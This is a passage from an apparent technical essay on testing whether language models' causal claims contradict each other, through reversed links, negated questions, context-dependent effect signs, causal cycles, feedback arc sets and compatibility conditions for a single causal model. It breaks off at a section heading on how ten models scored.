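Experts could label a random sample of reversed links as true or false. About 400 links would be enough to estimate the share that are true to within five percentage points. But the labels would have to be good, which is hard, as Allein and colleagues' human check shows. Ten master's and PhD students from a communication faculty judged 36 of o1's chains in their original direction, with four students judging each chain. By majority vote they found every link causal in 27 chains, but their individual judgments agreed little more than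 by chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The students' majority and the models disagreed about half of the chains.

In one of those chains, climate change leads to ocean acidification and eventually to the collapse of fish populations. All four students accepted it, but nearly all the models rejected it. Climate scientists would be better judges, but the models were arguably right, since absorbed carbon dioxide, not a warming climate, makes the oceans more acidic.

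Giving each variable a date, such as weight in January and exercise in February, would remove much of the ambiguity. Yes can't be the correct answer to both "Does ice loss in 2020 affect warming in 2030?" and "Does warming in 2030 affect ice loss in 2020?", even if ice and temperature affect each other.

### Graded judgments and negated questions

A model can also contradict itself about how strongly a fact supports or undermines a causal claim. *Nuance Matters* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,970 causal claims that further facts could strengthen or weaken, such as the claim that closer global economic integration widens income disparities. For each claim, a model received one supporting fact and one undermining fact, and wrote two stronger and two weaker versions of each. The model had thereby ordered ten facts from most undermining to most supporting. The same model then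 had to rank those ten facts.

A model contradicts itself about sign when it writes a fact as a reason to believe a claim and then ranks it below a reason to doubt the claim. The better models rarely did this. GPT-4o ranked the supporting fact above the undermining one in 96% of comparisons, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B each did so in 89%. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, did so in 50%, the rate expected from random ordering.

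The models did worse at keeping the order within each side. Cui and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. GPT-4o scored 0.32 for supporting facts and 0.23 for undermining ones, so it kept 66% and 61% of the pairs in their original order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, keeping 81% and 72% in order.

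This weakness is hard to see in the overall tau, which covers all ten facts, because 25 of the 45 pairs have one fact from each side. A model that separated the two sides perfectly and then ordered the facts within each side at random would still average a tau of 0.56, not far below GPT-4o's 0.64. Some of the disagreement may also come from the writing stage. If a model is asked for a stronger version and fails to write one, a later ranking that places its attempt lower is the better judgment. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

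Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, ran more general tests of order and negation, including on judgments of temporal and causal relations between events. To test order, they swapped which event the prompt mentioned first and checked whether the judgment stayed the same. Unlike reversal, this swap doesn't change the claim, so any change in the answer is an error. To test negation, they asked about the opposite relation and checked whether the judgment flipped.

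DeepSeek's V2 chat model did best, passing 92% of the order tests and 91% of the negation tests. Llama 2 7B passed 56% and 50%, close to chance. A high score on one kind of test didn't guarantee a high score on the other, since Gemma 2 9B passed 87% of the order tests but only 67% of the negation tests.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. It raised Llama 3 8B's negation score from 63% to 79% but cut its order score from 80% to 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons afresh for each comparison may apply a slightly different standard each time. That seems plausible for these models, but it may not hold for newer ones trained specifically to reason. DeepSeek's model agreed with the human labels on only 74% of pairs, which means many of its consistent answers were wrong.

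### When opposite answers are both right

All of these tests assume that there is one correct answer to repeat, but an effect can differ between places, periods and populations. For example, a monsoon downpour causes flooding in a city with poor drainage, but light rain in a well-drained city doesn't. Feng and colleagues, who use this example, found that models changed their answers about the same causal relation when the context changed, much as people did.

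In economics, even the sign of an effect can depend on the circumstances. In textbook theory, a minimum wage lowers employment in a competitive labour market, but a modest one can raise it where a single employer dominates. If a model answers "lowers" in one conversation and "raises" in another, the two answers may describe different markets.

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could handle such changes. It used 10,490 causal findings from 2,595 studies in leading economics and finance journals, each with a description of the setting in which it held. The best models predicted the sign of an effect in a single setting with about 84% accuracy. In a harder test, models predicted the sign in one setting after seeing it in another. Average accuracy over 19 models was 74.75%, but fell to 44.27% when the two settings had different signs. The models tended to repeat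 the sign from the first setting.

Here the models were too consistent, keeping the same sign in settings where it should have changed. A test that treated every difference in sign as a contradiction would count this mistake as correct. The fairest test would therefore include both settings where the sign should stay the same and settings where it should change.

Lee and colleagues also found that models were right only 19.16% of the time when the study had found no statistically significant effect. In some of those cases the model may have been right about the world, because a study that is too small can miss a real effect. But a model that rarely says "no effect" also makes few denials that could contradict its other claims.

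The answers a test offers affect how many contradictions it can find. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), the prompt describes the context, names a treatment and an outcome, and offers four answers: positive, negative, none, and mixed. "Mixed" means that the effect varies between subgroups or methods of analysis, so a model doesn't have to pick a single direction for an effect that varies. But a model that always answers "mixed" can never contradict itself, so a report should give the share of "mixed" answers alongside the contradiction rate.

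### Sorting disagreements

If opposite claims can both be true, a list of disagreements still needs sorting. *PROMETHEUS* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a successor to DEMOCRITUS that attempts this. The system works mainly on claims extracted from documents, not claims that a model generates freely. It assigns each claim to one or more contexts, such as a population, a period or a method of measurement. For each context, it builds a table of which outcomes tend to follow which conditions and records how much evidence supports each entry.

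The system then compares tables wherever they overlap. The basic measure is the average gap between matching entries, with less weight on poorly supported ones. Mahadevan also records the largest gap, because an average can hide a serious conflict. If two tables share ten equally weighted entries, and nine agree exactly but one differs by 0.9, the average gap is only 0.09. The system can merge tables that are close enough. Otherwise, it keeps them separate and records the disagreement as one of four kinds, depending on the amount of evidence, the direction of the claims, their dates and their contexts.

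Researchers have studied whether GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which treat obesity and diabetes, affect the risk of paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving its contents along. Suppose one claim is that the drugs raise this risk and another is that they lower it. This pair could be any of the four kinds. It is a contradiction if both claims concern the same kind of patient, dose and period. It is drift if the claims have changed over time, for instance because newer studies found the opposite. It is dependence on regime if the drugs raise the risk under some conditions and lower it under others, and underdetermination if there is too little evidence to tell.

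In Mahadevan's run on 11 papers about GLP-1 drugs, the system found a disagreement about paralytic ileus between observational studies and studies that use inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. But it listed what looks like the same causal question three times, under slightly different names, and gave conflicting answers. It marked the two entries about "GLP-1RA signaling" as obstructed, meaning that it did not merge the claims. It marked the third, about "increased GLP-1 receptor agonist signaling", as merged, with agreement that the drugs are protective.

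The system can also count compatible claims as a disagreement. In one of the obstructed entries, one claim was that the drugs "affect" the risk and the other was that they "reduce" it, but reducing a risk is one way of affecting it. The same two verbs appear in the obstruction the system reported in a run on ocean warming, about young sea creatures and kelp forests.

*ODYSSEY* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a later system with an explicit rule for joining two contexts. The system grades claims from "unsupported" to "directly confirmed" and joins the contexts only if the claims they share are at least plausible and none is unsupported in either. This is cautious, but it treats missing evidence like counterevidence, even though a document that never mentions a side effect doesn't contradict one that does.

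Sorting would be just as useful for a model's own claims, with each conversation treated as a context. The researcher could ask the model which population and period each answer referred to. If it named different ones for two conflicting answers, the researcher could ask both questions again, specifying the same population and period for both. If the answers still conflicted, that would be much better evidence of an inconsistent belief. However, a model might also make up a difference in context that excuses a mistake.

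### Contradiction rates across domains

The studies above can't show whether models contradict themselves more about economics than about medicine or car engines. Their rates (half of the reversed climate links, a third of Gemma's negated questions, and the errors on the signs of economic effects) are shares of different sets of items and come from different models.

A contradiction rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Suppose a model makes 1,000 causal claims, and 20 pairs of them contradict each other, with no claim in more than one of those pairs. Then 4% of the claims are involved in a contradiction. If 100 pairs of claims concern the same two variables, 20% of those pairs conflict. Of all 499,500 possible pairs, about 0.004% conflict.

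The choice of check also matters. Mahadevan ran PROMETHEUS on three collections of papers and compared each context with the whole collection twice, once using the tables themselves and once using condensed versions.

| Subject | Contexts compared | Failed on the tables | Failed on the condensed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean warming | 198 | 38 (19.2%) | 4 (2.0%) |
| GLP-1 drugs | 190 | 41 (21.6%) | 4 (2.1%) |
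| Resveratrol in red wine | 226 | 49 (21.7%) | 5 (2.2%) |

These failure rates describe published texts, not a model's beliefs, and they aren't contradiction rates by domain, because a context can also fail by overlapping too little with the rest. In the ocean run, one failed context was about territorial disputes in Antarctica and had been included by accident. The failure rates are also strikingly similar across three very different literatures, which might reflect the system's thresholds more than the state of the evidence.

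Merging adds another source of variation. Leaving synonyms separate hides contradictions, as the last section described, but merging whole claims by similarity would be worse. Feng and colleagues measured the similarity between "smoking causes lung cancer" and "lung cancer causes smoking" as 0.99 out of 1. A program that removed near-duplicates by this measure would delete the contradictions that a reversal test is meant to find.

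Comparable rates would require the same test in every domain. One workable design is as follows:

1. Take about 700 pairs of causes and outcomes per domain from published studies, each with a stated population and period. The collection by Lee and colleagues could supply the economic pairs, and clinical trials the medical ones.
2. Ask three separate yes-or-no questions about each pair: whether the average total effect is positive, whether it is negative, and whether it is zero. Put each question in ten different wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and take the most common answer.
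3. Ask everything once with the population and period stated and once without.
4. Add pairs of settings for which good studies found opposite signs, and check that the model changes its answer.

Exactly one of the three questions in step 2 should get a yes. Random answers would meet this condition three times out of eight, so a contradiction rate of 62.5% would be no better than chance. Testing 700 pairs would detect a difference between true rates of 10% and 15% about four times out of five. Each domain would require 42,000 requests before step 4, far fewer than Kumar and colleagues needed.

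Step 3 would distinguish real contradictions from conflicts caused by unstated differences in context. If a model contradicts itself on 15% of economic pairs without context and on 3% with it, most of the conflicts probably arose because its answers applied to different settings. If the rate hardly changes, differences in context don't explain the conflicts.

The domains should also contain the same proportions of positive, negative and zero effects. Models are very poor at recognising null results, so a domain with many of them could look more contradictory for that reason alone.

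## Cycles among a model's causal claims

A model that affirms a causal claim and its reverse has drawn a cycle of two arrows. Longer cycles are harder to notice because no two of their claims concern the same pair of variables. Suppose a model affirms these seven claims in separate conversations:

- Long working hours cause stress.
- Stress causes poor sleep.
- Poor sleep causes fatigue.
- Fatigue causes stress.
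- Stress causes high blood pressure.
- Fatigue causes high blood pressure.
- High blood pressure causes poor sleep.

Each of the seven claims is at least arguable, but together they form a cycle in which stress leads to poor sleep, poor sleep to fatigue, and fatigue back to stress. If a causal graph has no cycles, its variables can be listed so that every arrow points down the list. The cycle makes such a list impossible for these claims.

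Mixing up direct and total effects doesn't create a cycle by itself, because indirect effects also run from earlier variables to later ones, so cycles are easier to interpret than many other conflicts. The main complication is that some real systems contain feedback, and stress, sleep and fatigue may well form such a system.

### Finding the cycles

Depth-first search is the usual way to find cycles. The program starts at any variable and follows arrows, recording its current route. If an arrow leads to a variable already on the route, the graph contains a cycle. At a dead end, the program steps back and tries the next arrow. It never searches from the same variable twice, so it follows each arrow only once, and even a graph with tens of thousands of arrows takes very little time to check.

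Depth-first search determines whether a graph has a cycle, but it doesn't always find every cycle. In the example, a search from working hours goes to stress, then poor sleep, then fatigue. One arrow from fatigue leads back to stress, which completes a cycle. The other leads to high blood pressure and from there to poor sleep, which completes a second. The program then returns to stress, whose remaining arrow leads to high blood pressure. Because it has already searched from there, it stops and misses a third cycle, stress → high blood pressure → poor sleep → fatigue → stress.

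It also finds the strongly connected components, which are groups of variables where a path of arrows leads from each variable to every other. Here stress, poor sleep, fatigue and high blood pressure form one component, and working hours is a component by itself. Every cycle lies inside a single component, so a researcher can see which part of the graph needs attention.

### Why the number of cycles misleads

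Suppose a model puts 20 variables in a perfect order and draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, 190 in all, except that it reverses the arrow between the first and the last. Every path from the first variable to the last through one or more of the 18 in between now forms a cycle, because the reversed arrow leads back to the first. That one wrong answer creates 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 cycles. If the model had drawn only the 19 arrows between neighbours on the list, adding the same wrong arrow would have created one cycle.

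The number of cycles therefore depends heavily on how many other claims the model makes, including true ones. Two other measures are less sensitive to this.

One is the share of cyclic triples, meaning groups of three variables whose arrows run in a circle. In the complete graph with one reversed arrow, 18 of the 1,140 triples are cyclic, or 1.6%. When there is an arrow between every pair, counting cyclic triples is easy. A triple has no cycle exactly when one of its variables points to both of the others, and a variable with *s* outgoing arrows does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples. So for *n* variables:

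cyclic triples = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − the sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 over all variables

Stress, poor sleep, fatigue and high blood pressure have an arrow between every pair. Within this group, stress and fatigue each have two outgoing arrows, and poor sleep and high blood pressure each have one. The number of cyclic triples is 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.

The other measure is the size of the smallest feedback arc set, which is the fewest arrows that can be removed to leave no cycles. It is 1 in both 20-variable graphs. It is also 1 in the stress example, because all three cycles include the arrow from poor sleep to fatigue. Without that arrow, the remaining six all point from earlier to later variables in the order working hours, fatigue, stress, high blood pressure, poor sleep.

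In that example, the arrow the measure singles out is probably the most certain of the seven claims. The smallest feedback arc set measures how far a graph is from having no cycles, but it doesn't identify the false claims. It also misses errors that create no cycle. If a model reverses the arrow between two neighbours in a complete order, for example, the result is a different complete order.

### What to expect by chance

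If a coin toss decides the direction of every arrow, a triple of variables has eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, so a quarter of triples are cyclic on average. For larger sets, *k* variables can form (*k* − 1)! different cycles that pass through all of them, each with probability 1/2ᵏ. Adding these probabilities over every set of three or more variables gives the expected total number of cycles.

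| Variables | Triples | Cyclic triples expected | Cycles of any length expected | Chance of no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 7 | 35 | 8.75 | 56 | 1 in 416 |
| 10 | 120 | 30 | 3,394 | 1 in 9.7 million |
| 20 | 1,140 | 285 | about 960 billion | 1 in 6 × 10³⁸ |

With coin tosses, the number of cyclic triples varies fairly little around its average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 for 7 variables and 14.6 for 20. A model with 200 cyclic triples among 20 variables is therefore clearly doing better than coin tosses, although its claims still form many cycles.

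These figures assume an arrow between every pair. If the model can also answer "no effect", the baseline should count only triples in which all three pairs have an arrow. Choosing the arrows' directions by coin toss would make a quarter of those triples cyclic. The stress example has four such triples, so chance would produce one cycle on average, and the model produced two. The model did worse than chance by this measure, but removing a single arrow would eliminate both cycles. With so few triples, both results are weak evidence.

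In a sparse graph, it is also necessary to search for longer cycles, because four variables can form a cycle without any cyclic triple. In a complete graph, checking triples is enough to rule out all cycles, since any longer cycle has an arrow cutting across it that creates a shorter one.

The size of the smallest feedback arc set in a random graph has no simple formula. The set never contains more than half the arrows, because in any ordering of the variables at least half the arrows point the same way along the list, and removing the others breaks every cycle. For a closer baseline, a researcher can keep the same pairs of variables connected, randomize the directions of the arrows a thousand times, and compute the measure each time. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large graph, but it is rarely difficult with 20 variables.

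### Thousands of cycles from older models

The best-known cycle counts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Vashishtha and colleagues used three methods to question GPT-3.5 about the variables in several published graphs. The first asked about one pair at a time. The second also asked about single pairs, but the prompt included the names of all the variables, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The third was their own three-variable method.

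| Published graph | Pairs | Pairs with extra help | Three variables at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-M (lung disease, 7 variables) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 684 | 0 | 0 |
| Covid-19 | over 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Child (heart disease in newborns, 20 variables) | over 3,000 | over 500 | 0 |
| Neuropathic (nerve pain, 22 variables) | over 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When asked about pairs of variables, GPT-4 produced over 10,000 cycles on the Child graph, so it looks much less coherent than GPT-3.5. But its graph was closer to the published one, with 148 differences (missing, extra or reversed arrows) compared with 177 for GPT-3.5.

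Those differences also show that both graphs were dense. The Child graph has 25 arrows and 165 pairs of variables with no arrow between them. At most 25 of the differences can be missing or reversed arrows, so GPT-3.5 must have added at least 152 arrows and GPT-4 at least 123. In a graph that dense, a few wrong arrows can produce thousands of cycles. For example, if variables are ordered and each has an arrow to every later one, reversing a single arrow between variables 15 places apart creates 16,383 cycles. The cycle counts are therefore compatible with anything from a few errors to widespread ones, and the size of the smallest feedback arc set would have been far more informative.

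Extra help removed every cycle from two of the graphs and nearly all from a third (second column), without any program to delete them. Some of the original cycles must therefore have come from the way the researchers asked. However, the extra help also led GPT-3.5 to draw fewer arrows in at least some cases, which leaves less room for cycles.

### Why three-variable prompts gave none

The three-variable method prompts the model to avoid cycles within each group of three. A vote then combines the groups' answers, and GPT-4 breaks any ties. The combined graph can still contain cycles, so a program removes the arrows on which the votes were most divided.

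The zeros in the last column are therefore not evidence that GPT-3.5's claims fit together. Two much smaller models, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B, also scored zero on the graphs Vashishtha and colleagues report for them, including Child. On the Neuropathic graph, 13 of the 22 variables ended up with no arrows, so only nine could have been part of a cycle.

Vashishtha and colleagues also offer a proof that the ban on cycles makes individual answers more accurate on average. Suppose a model has already answered A → C and C → B. The ban then rules out B → A, leaving only A → B or no arrow. If B → A is wrong, the ban removes one of the two wrong options, and the model's error rate falls from ε to ε/(2 − ε). If B → A is right, the model is certain to be wrong. The proof averages over all 25 acyclic graphs with three variables and assumes that both wrong options are equally likely.

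For a model that errs 20% of the time, the published formula gives an error rate of about 10% under the ban. That is too low, because two correct earlier answers rule out a wrong option in only four of the 25 graphs. The formula seems to be wrong because part of its sum includes only one possible relation between A and B instead of all of them. Correcting this gives an error rate of 20.9%, slightly worse than without the ban. If the method makes answers more accurate, as the experiments suggest, the extra variable in the prompt and the voting are more likely reasons than the ban.

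People produce cycles too. Vashishtha and colleagues recruited 15 annotators with undergraduate training in science or engineering but none in causality, and assigned three to each graph. When asked about pairs of variables, the annotators averaged 3 cycles on the seven-variable Asia-M graph, where GPT-3.5 produced 7. They averaged 0.67 on a six-variable graph and produced none on two five-variable graphs. They also produced none when they considered three variables at a time, although an oracle that knew the published graph broke their ties.

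### Few results for newer models

There are few published cycle results for models from 2025 and 2026, and none gives a clean count for a leading model. One reason is that researchers mostly want usable graphs, so they prevent cycles instead of counting them. For example, *CauScientist* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to produce a graph with no cycles and adds that "this is critical".

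Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini for lists of required and forbidden arrows. They ran the same prompt five times and kept only the arrows that appeared in all five lists. Their program then combined these with statistical evidence under a rule that excludes cycles. This is a sensible way to get reliable arrows, but each step removes some of the evidence that a consistency test needs.

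Asking for an order has the same effect. Lin and colleagues point out that asking an imperfect expert about individual arrows can produce cycles, and they consider questions about order more robust. Their method gives each variable a score for how far upstream it lies, and scores can't form a cycle. An expert with contradictory beliefs would produce uncertain scores instead.

Kumar and colleagues scored each arrow separately, but they did not enforce acyclicity, so their 2.5 million answers are well suited to a search for cycles. The answers very likely contain some. More than a quarter of unlinked pairs were affirmed, so each variable in the 186-variable graph would have about 50 false outgoing arrows on average, and those arrows could avoid cycles only if they all followed a single ordering of the variables.

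*Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (Allein and Moens, 2026) comes closest to measuring these cycles directly. Allein and Moens built graphs of the steps between causes and effects in online climate debates and recorded the share of graphs that contained a cycle. Cycles became more common when they pooled the arrows from several models, but a cycle in a pooled graph may show only that two models disagree. The models were also mostly from 2024. They note that different wordings of the same event often fail to match, which probably hides some cycles.

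Baldo and colleagues provide indirect evidence on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. Their method, explained below, can leave arrows undirected if they belong to a cycle or if both directions score equally. On two of 12 graphs, every arrow got a direction, so there were no cycles. In most cases, though, at least one arrow connected to the variable whose effect they wanted to estimate remained undirected, and the results don't show whether this was because of a cycle or a tie.

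The closest comparison for leading models concerns preferences rather than causal claims. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models compare six answers to a question, two at a time and in both orders. They counted how many of the 30 judgments would have to change to give a consistent ranking, which is close to the size of a smallest feedback arc set. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Human judges' judgments needed an average of 6.5 changes on the hard questions. Preferences between similar answers are probably less stable than beliefs about medicine, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often causal claims form cycles, but the study shows that the measurement is practical with current models.

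### Repairing a cyclic graph

The smallest feedback arc set treats all arrows alike, so in the stress example it discards the claim that poor sleep causes fatigue. Baldo and colleagues avoid this by weighing each arrow by its consistency score, the share of reworded questions to which the model answers yes. Reversing an arrow loses the difference between its score and that of the reverse. Here are some invented scores for the example:

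| Arrow | Score | Score of the reverse | Loss if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress → poor sleep | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor sleep → fatigue | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Fatigue → stress | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Stress → high blood pressure | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fatigue → high blood pressure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| High blood pressure → poor sleep | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Reversing the arrow from poor sleep to fatigue would remove every cycle but lose 0.8. Reversing two weaker arrows, from fatigue to stress and from high blood pressure to poor sleep, loses only 0.3. The best-supported order is therefore stress, poor sleep, fatigue, high blood pressure.

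Several orders can tie. If reversing the arrow from stress to poor sleep also lost only 0.2, the order poor sleep, fatigue, stress, high blood pressure would be equally good. The method returns all such orders. After finding one solution, it forbids reversing some of the arrows that the solution reversed and searches again. If the new result loses more, it abandons that line of search, because further restrictions can't improve the result. A long list of tied orders shows which questions the model's answers leave open. But with only ten rewordings, scores move in steps of 0.1, so some ties will be due to rounding.

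As an alternative, Baldo and colleagues suggest removing the direction of every arrow in a cycle, then restoring a direction only where the opposite one would create a new cycle. Similarly, when Vashishtha and colleagues pass an order to a causal discovery program, they give all the variables in a cycle the same rank. Both approaches leave the order open where the model's answers don't determine it, which seems more honest than picking one.

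A newer practice is to have the model review its own cycles. *Augur* (2025) first has the model judge pairs of variables, then lists the resulting arrows in a second prompt and asks the model to find any cycles, name the "weakest link" in each, and justify the choice.

*CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model. Three statistical programs vote on each arrow, and the model helps to decide some of the disputed ones. If the result contains a cycle, the model receives the whole cycle and an explanation of each variable. It can reverse or delete only those arrows on which the programs' votes were close. This step repeats until no cycle remains or the model runs out of options. If it runs out of options, the procedure deletes the least-supported arrows automatically. Since the arrows come partly from statistics, a cycle here may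 be a conflict between the model and the data rather than between two of the model's own claims.

### What repair hides

Repair removes cycles from any graph, even one with randomly chosen edges, so the absence of cycles after repair is no evidence that a model's causal claims are consistent.

Another approach is to show a model its own cycle and have it make the repair. If it reliably finds the false claim, that is a useful skill. But the prompt in *Augur* assumes that one arrow in each cycle must go, so it doesn't give the model the option of answering that the feedback is real. The correction also exists only in that conversation. Someone who asks about the deleted arrow in a new conversation will presumably get the original answer, because the model itself has not changed.

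A researcher who keeps the graph from before the repair can measure how inconsistent the answers were by the number of reversed arrows or the total loss in score. If the model made the repair, the researcher could list the same arrows in several orders and check whether it picks the same weakest link each time. The researcher could then ask about that link in fresh conversations, without mentioning the cycle, to test whether the model's confidence in the claim was already low.

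Preventing cycles in advance can also rule out true claims. In one method, Allein and Moens had models build chains of events step by step and kept them from reusing any word already in the chain. A chain that includes "sea temperature" then can't return to it, but it also can't include "air temperature", which could be a legitimate later step.

### When the feedback is real

The main objection to the test is that it penalizes a model for correctly describing real feedback, such as the loop between warming and melting ice. The stress example may be another such loop, since stress can disturb sleep and a tired person may find work more stressful.

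Assigning a time to each variable, as with exercise and weight in the first section, resolves many of these cases, but only if the time steps are short enough. With yearly averages, stress and sleep would still affect each other within the same year, so the cycle would remain.

Another option is a causal model that allows cycles. Let S be stress and P be sleep problems, and let *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects them:

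S = *a*P + *u*

P = *b*S + *v*

Solving the two equations gives S = (*u* + *av*)/(1 − *ab*). If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, an outside event that adds 1 to *u* eventually raises stress by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, because the extra stress disturbs sleep and the lost sleep adds more stress. If *ab* were 1 or more, stress and sleep problems would keep growing. Intervening on stress replaces the first equation with a fixed value, which cuts the loop. Sleep problems then change by *b* for each unit of stress. So both causal claims have a clear meaning and can be true together.

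But allowing cycles everywhere would make the test useless. Any set of arrows fits some cyclic model, so a researcher could dismiss every cycle as feedback, even though many cycles can't be. The Child graph, for example, includes reports of X-rays and other measurements, and an X-ray report doesn't cause the heart disease the baby was born with.

A better approach is to find out whether the model actually claims that there is feedback:

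1. Ask each question in several wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and keep the most common answer. Find the strongly connected components and the shortest cycles in each.
2. Classify a cycle as accidental if it includes a variable that nothing else on the list could affect, such as age or year of birth.
3. For each remaining cycle, ask about the total effect in both directions for every pair, without mentioning the cycle. In a real loop every variable affects every other, unless effects cancel, so a loop of three variables should get six yeses. A model that affirms the three arrows of the cycle but denies the three reverse effects isn't describing feedback.
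4. Repeat the questions with dates. The model should say yes to "Does fatigue on Tuesday morning affect stress on Tuesday afternoon?" and no to "Does fatigue on Tuesday morning affect stress on Monday?"
5. In a new conversation, name the variables and ask whether they form a feedback loop, and how long one round takes. Include some well-established loops and some false ones, made by adding a wrong arrow to a chain that has no feedback.

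A cycle counts as claimed feedback if the model passes steps 3 and 4 and, in step 5, recognises the loop while rejecting most of the false loops. Otherwise it counts as accidental. The order of the steps matters because a model that has just seen a cycle may well invent a plausible explanation for it. If a question allows only one direction per pair, the model can't express a loop in full, and its answers will look like an accidental cycle even if it would have affirmed all six effects.

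A loop that the model really claims can still be false, and experts or data have to settle that. Step 4 is the remaining check for consistency. If the researcher asks only whether earlier events affect later ones, every arrow points forward in time and no cycle is possible, whatever the model answers. Asking whether later events affect earlier ones does test the model, because a yes to any of these questions means that it has put an effect before its cause.

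## Whether yes-or-no claims fit a single causal model

The three answers about exercise, weight and diabetes are very unlikely to all be true, even though they contain no cycle. A search for cycles misses this conflict because it covers only the effects a model affirmed, and the conflict involves an effect the model denied. Such a search also leaves out claims about confounding, which can conflict with claims about effects.

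Jahn and Janzing's test covers denials and confounding as well as cycles. It needs an answer from the model for every pair of variables on whether one affects the other, in which direction, and whether the two are confounded. In the statement graph, an ordinary arrow stands for a total effect and a double-headed arrow (↔) for confounding. A pair can have both, so there are six possible answers.

### The three conditions

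A complete list fits a single causal graph if its statement graph meets three conditions, and only then:

1. The ordinary arrows form no cycle.
2. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, there is also an arrow from the first to the last.
3. Wherever a confounding path connects two variables, there is also a double-headed arrow between them.

A confounding path between two variables has an arrowhead pointing at each of them, and no two arrowheads meet at any variable in between. The simplest case is a common cause that is on the list, as in income ← literacy → life expectancy. Another is literacy ↔ income → happiness, where whatever affects both literacy and income also affects happiness through income.

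Three variables are enough to break each condition. Take a country's literacy rate, average income and life expectancy:

- **No cycles.** A model claims that literacy affects income, income affects life expectancy, and life expectancy affects literacy.
- **Chains.** It claims that literacy affects income and income affects life expectancy, but that literacy has no effect on life expectancy.
- **Confounding.** It claims that literacy affects both income and life expectancy, but that income and life expectancy are not confounded.

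The three conditions are sufficient because a statement graph that meets them is itself a causal model that implies every claim on the list. They are also necessary, because in any single model that implies all the claims, effects pass along chains and common causes affect everything downstream of them.

Confounding claims don't chain together the way claims about effects do. Smoking and income may share one cause, and income and happiness another, without smoking and happiness sharing any. A list of only confounding claims is therefore always consistent.

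The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model corrects its mistake and now claims that exercise affects diabetes. Its list still fails if it also claims that weight and diabetes are not confounded, because exercise affects both.

With three variables there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible lists, and 89 of them meet all three conditions. A model that chose among the six answers at random would therefore pass 41% of the time. This test is stricter than the one in the first section, which a model answering by coin flip would pass seven times out of eight.

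### Counting the edits

Most real lists fail at least one of the three conditions, so it is more useful to measure how badly they fail. The incompatibility score is the smallest number of arrows, of either kind, that someone would have to add or delete for a list to meet all three. Reversing an arrow counts as two edits.

If the model's answers include no claim of confounding, the original three answers about exercise score 1, because deleting either the arrow from exercise to weight or the arrow from weight to diabetes makes them fit together. Either deletion removes a true claim. The correct repair is to add the missing arrow from exercise to diabetes, but this takes two edits, because exercise then becomes a common cause of weight and diabetes and the graph also needs a double-headed arrow. Like the smallest feedback arc set, the score measures how far the claims are from fitting together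 but doesn't identify the false ones.

Computing the score exactly is NP-hard. Suppose a model labels every pair confounded and its ordinary arrows form no cycle. The first and third conditions then hold, so the score is the smallest number of arrows that must be added or deleted to make the second hold. Computer scientists had already proved that problem NP-hard, and any fast method for computing the score would also solve it quickly.

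Jahn and Janzing therefore use an approximation that handles the conditions one after another:

1. **Remove the cycles.** The program puts the variables in order. One with no incoming arrows goes to the front and one with no outgoing arrows to the back. If there is neither, the variable with the largest surplus of outgoing over incoming arrows goes next from the front. The program then deletes every arrow that points backwards.
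2. **Complete the chains.** The program works out which arrows the second condition requires but the graph lacks. It deletes whichever existing arrow most reduces the number missing, and repeats this until no deletion helps. Then it adds the arrows that are still missing.
3. **Complete the confounding.** The program leaves the ordinary arrows alone and treats the double-headed ones in the same way, deleting those that require many others and then adding what is missing.

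The total number of edits is never below the true score, so a total of zero means the true score is also zero, but the total can be much higher than the true score. Suppose seven variables are in a perfect order, with an arrow from each to every later one and no declared confounding. The first two steps change nothing. The third adds a double-headed arrow between every pair that shares a cause, which is every pair that excludes the first variable, so the program reports 15 edits. Nine are enough, because one can delete the three arrows among the first three variables and add a double-headed arrow between each pair of the last four.

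With seven variables, an exact answer can often be computed. There are 63 possible arrows to add or delete (two directions and one double-headed arrow for each of 21 pairs). Checking whether three or fewer edits are enough means trying 41,728 combinations, which a computer can do quickly. The approximation matters more for long lists of variables and for high scores, where the exact number is less interesting.

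Jahn and Janzing used simulations to test how well the approximate score tracks real errors. They generated random causal graphs, derived the true claims about every pair, and then added or deleted a known number of arrows. The average score rose with the number of errors. It stayed close to that number for small or sparse graphs and overshot it for large, dense ones. Undoing the errors always restores a consistent list, so the exact score can't exceed the number of errors, and the overshoot must come from the approximation. In an earlier draft, Jahn and Janzing also found slight undercounts for small or sparse graphs, which can arise when another causal model fits the corrupted claims better than the true one.

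### How ten models scored

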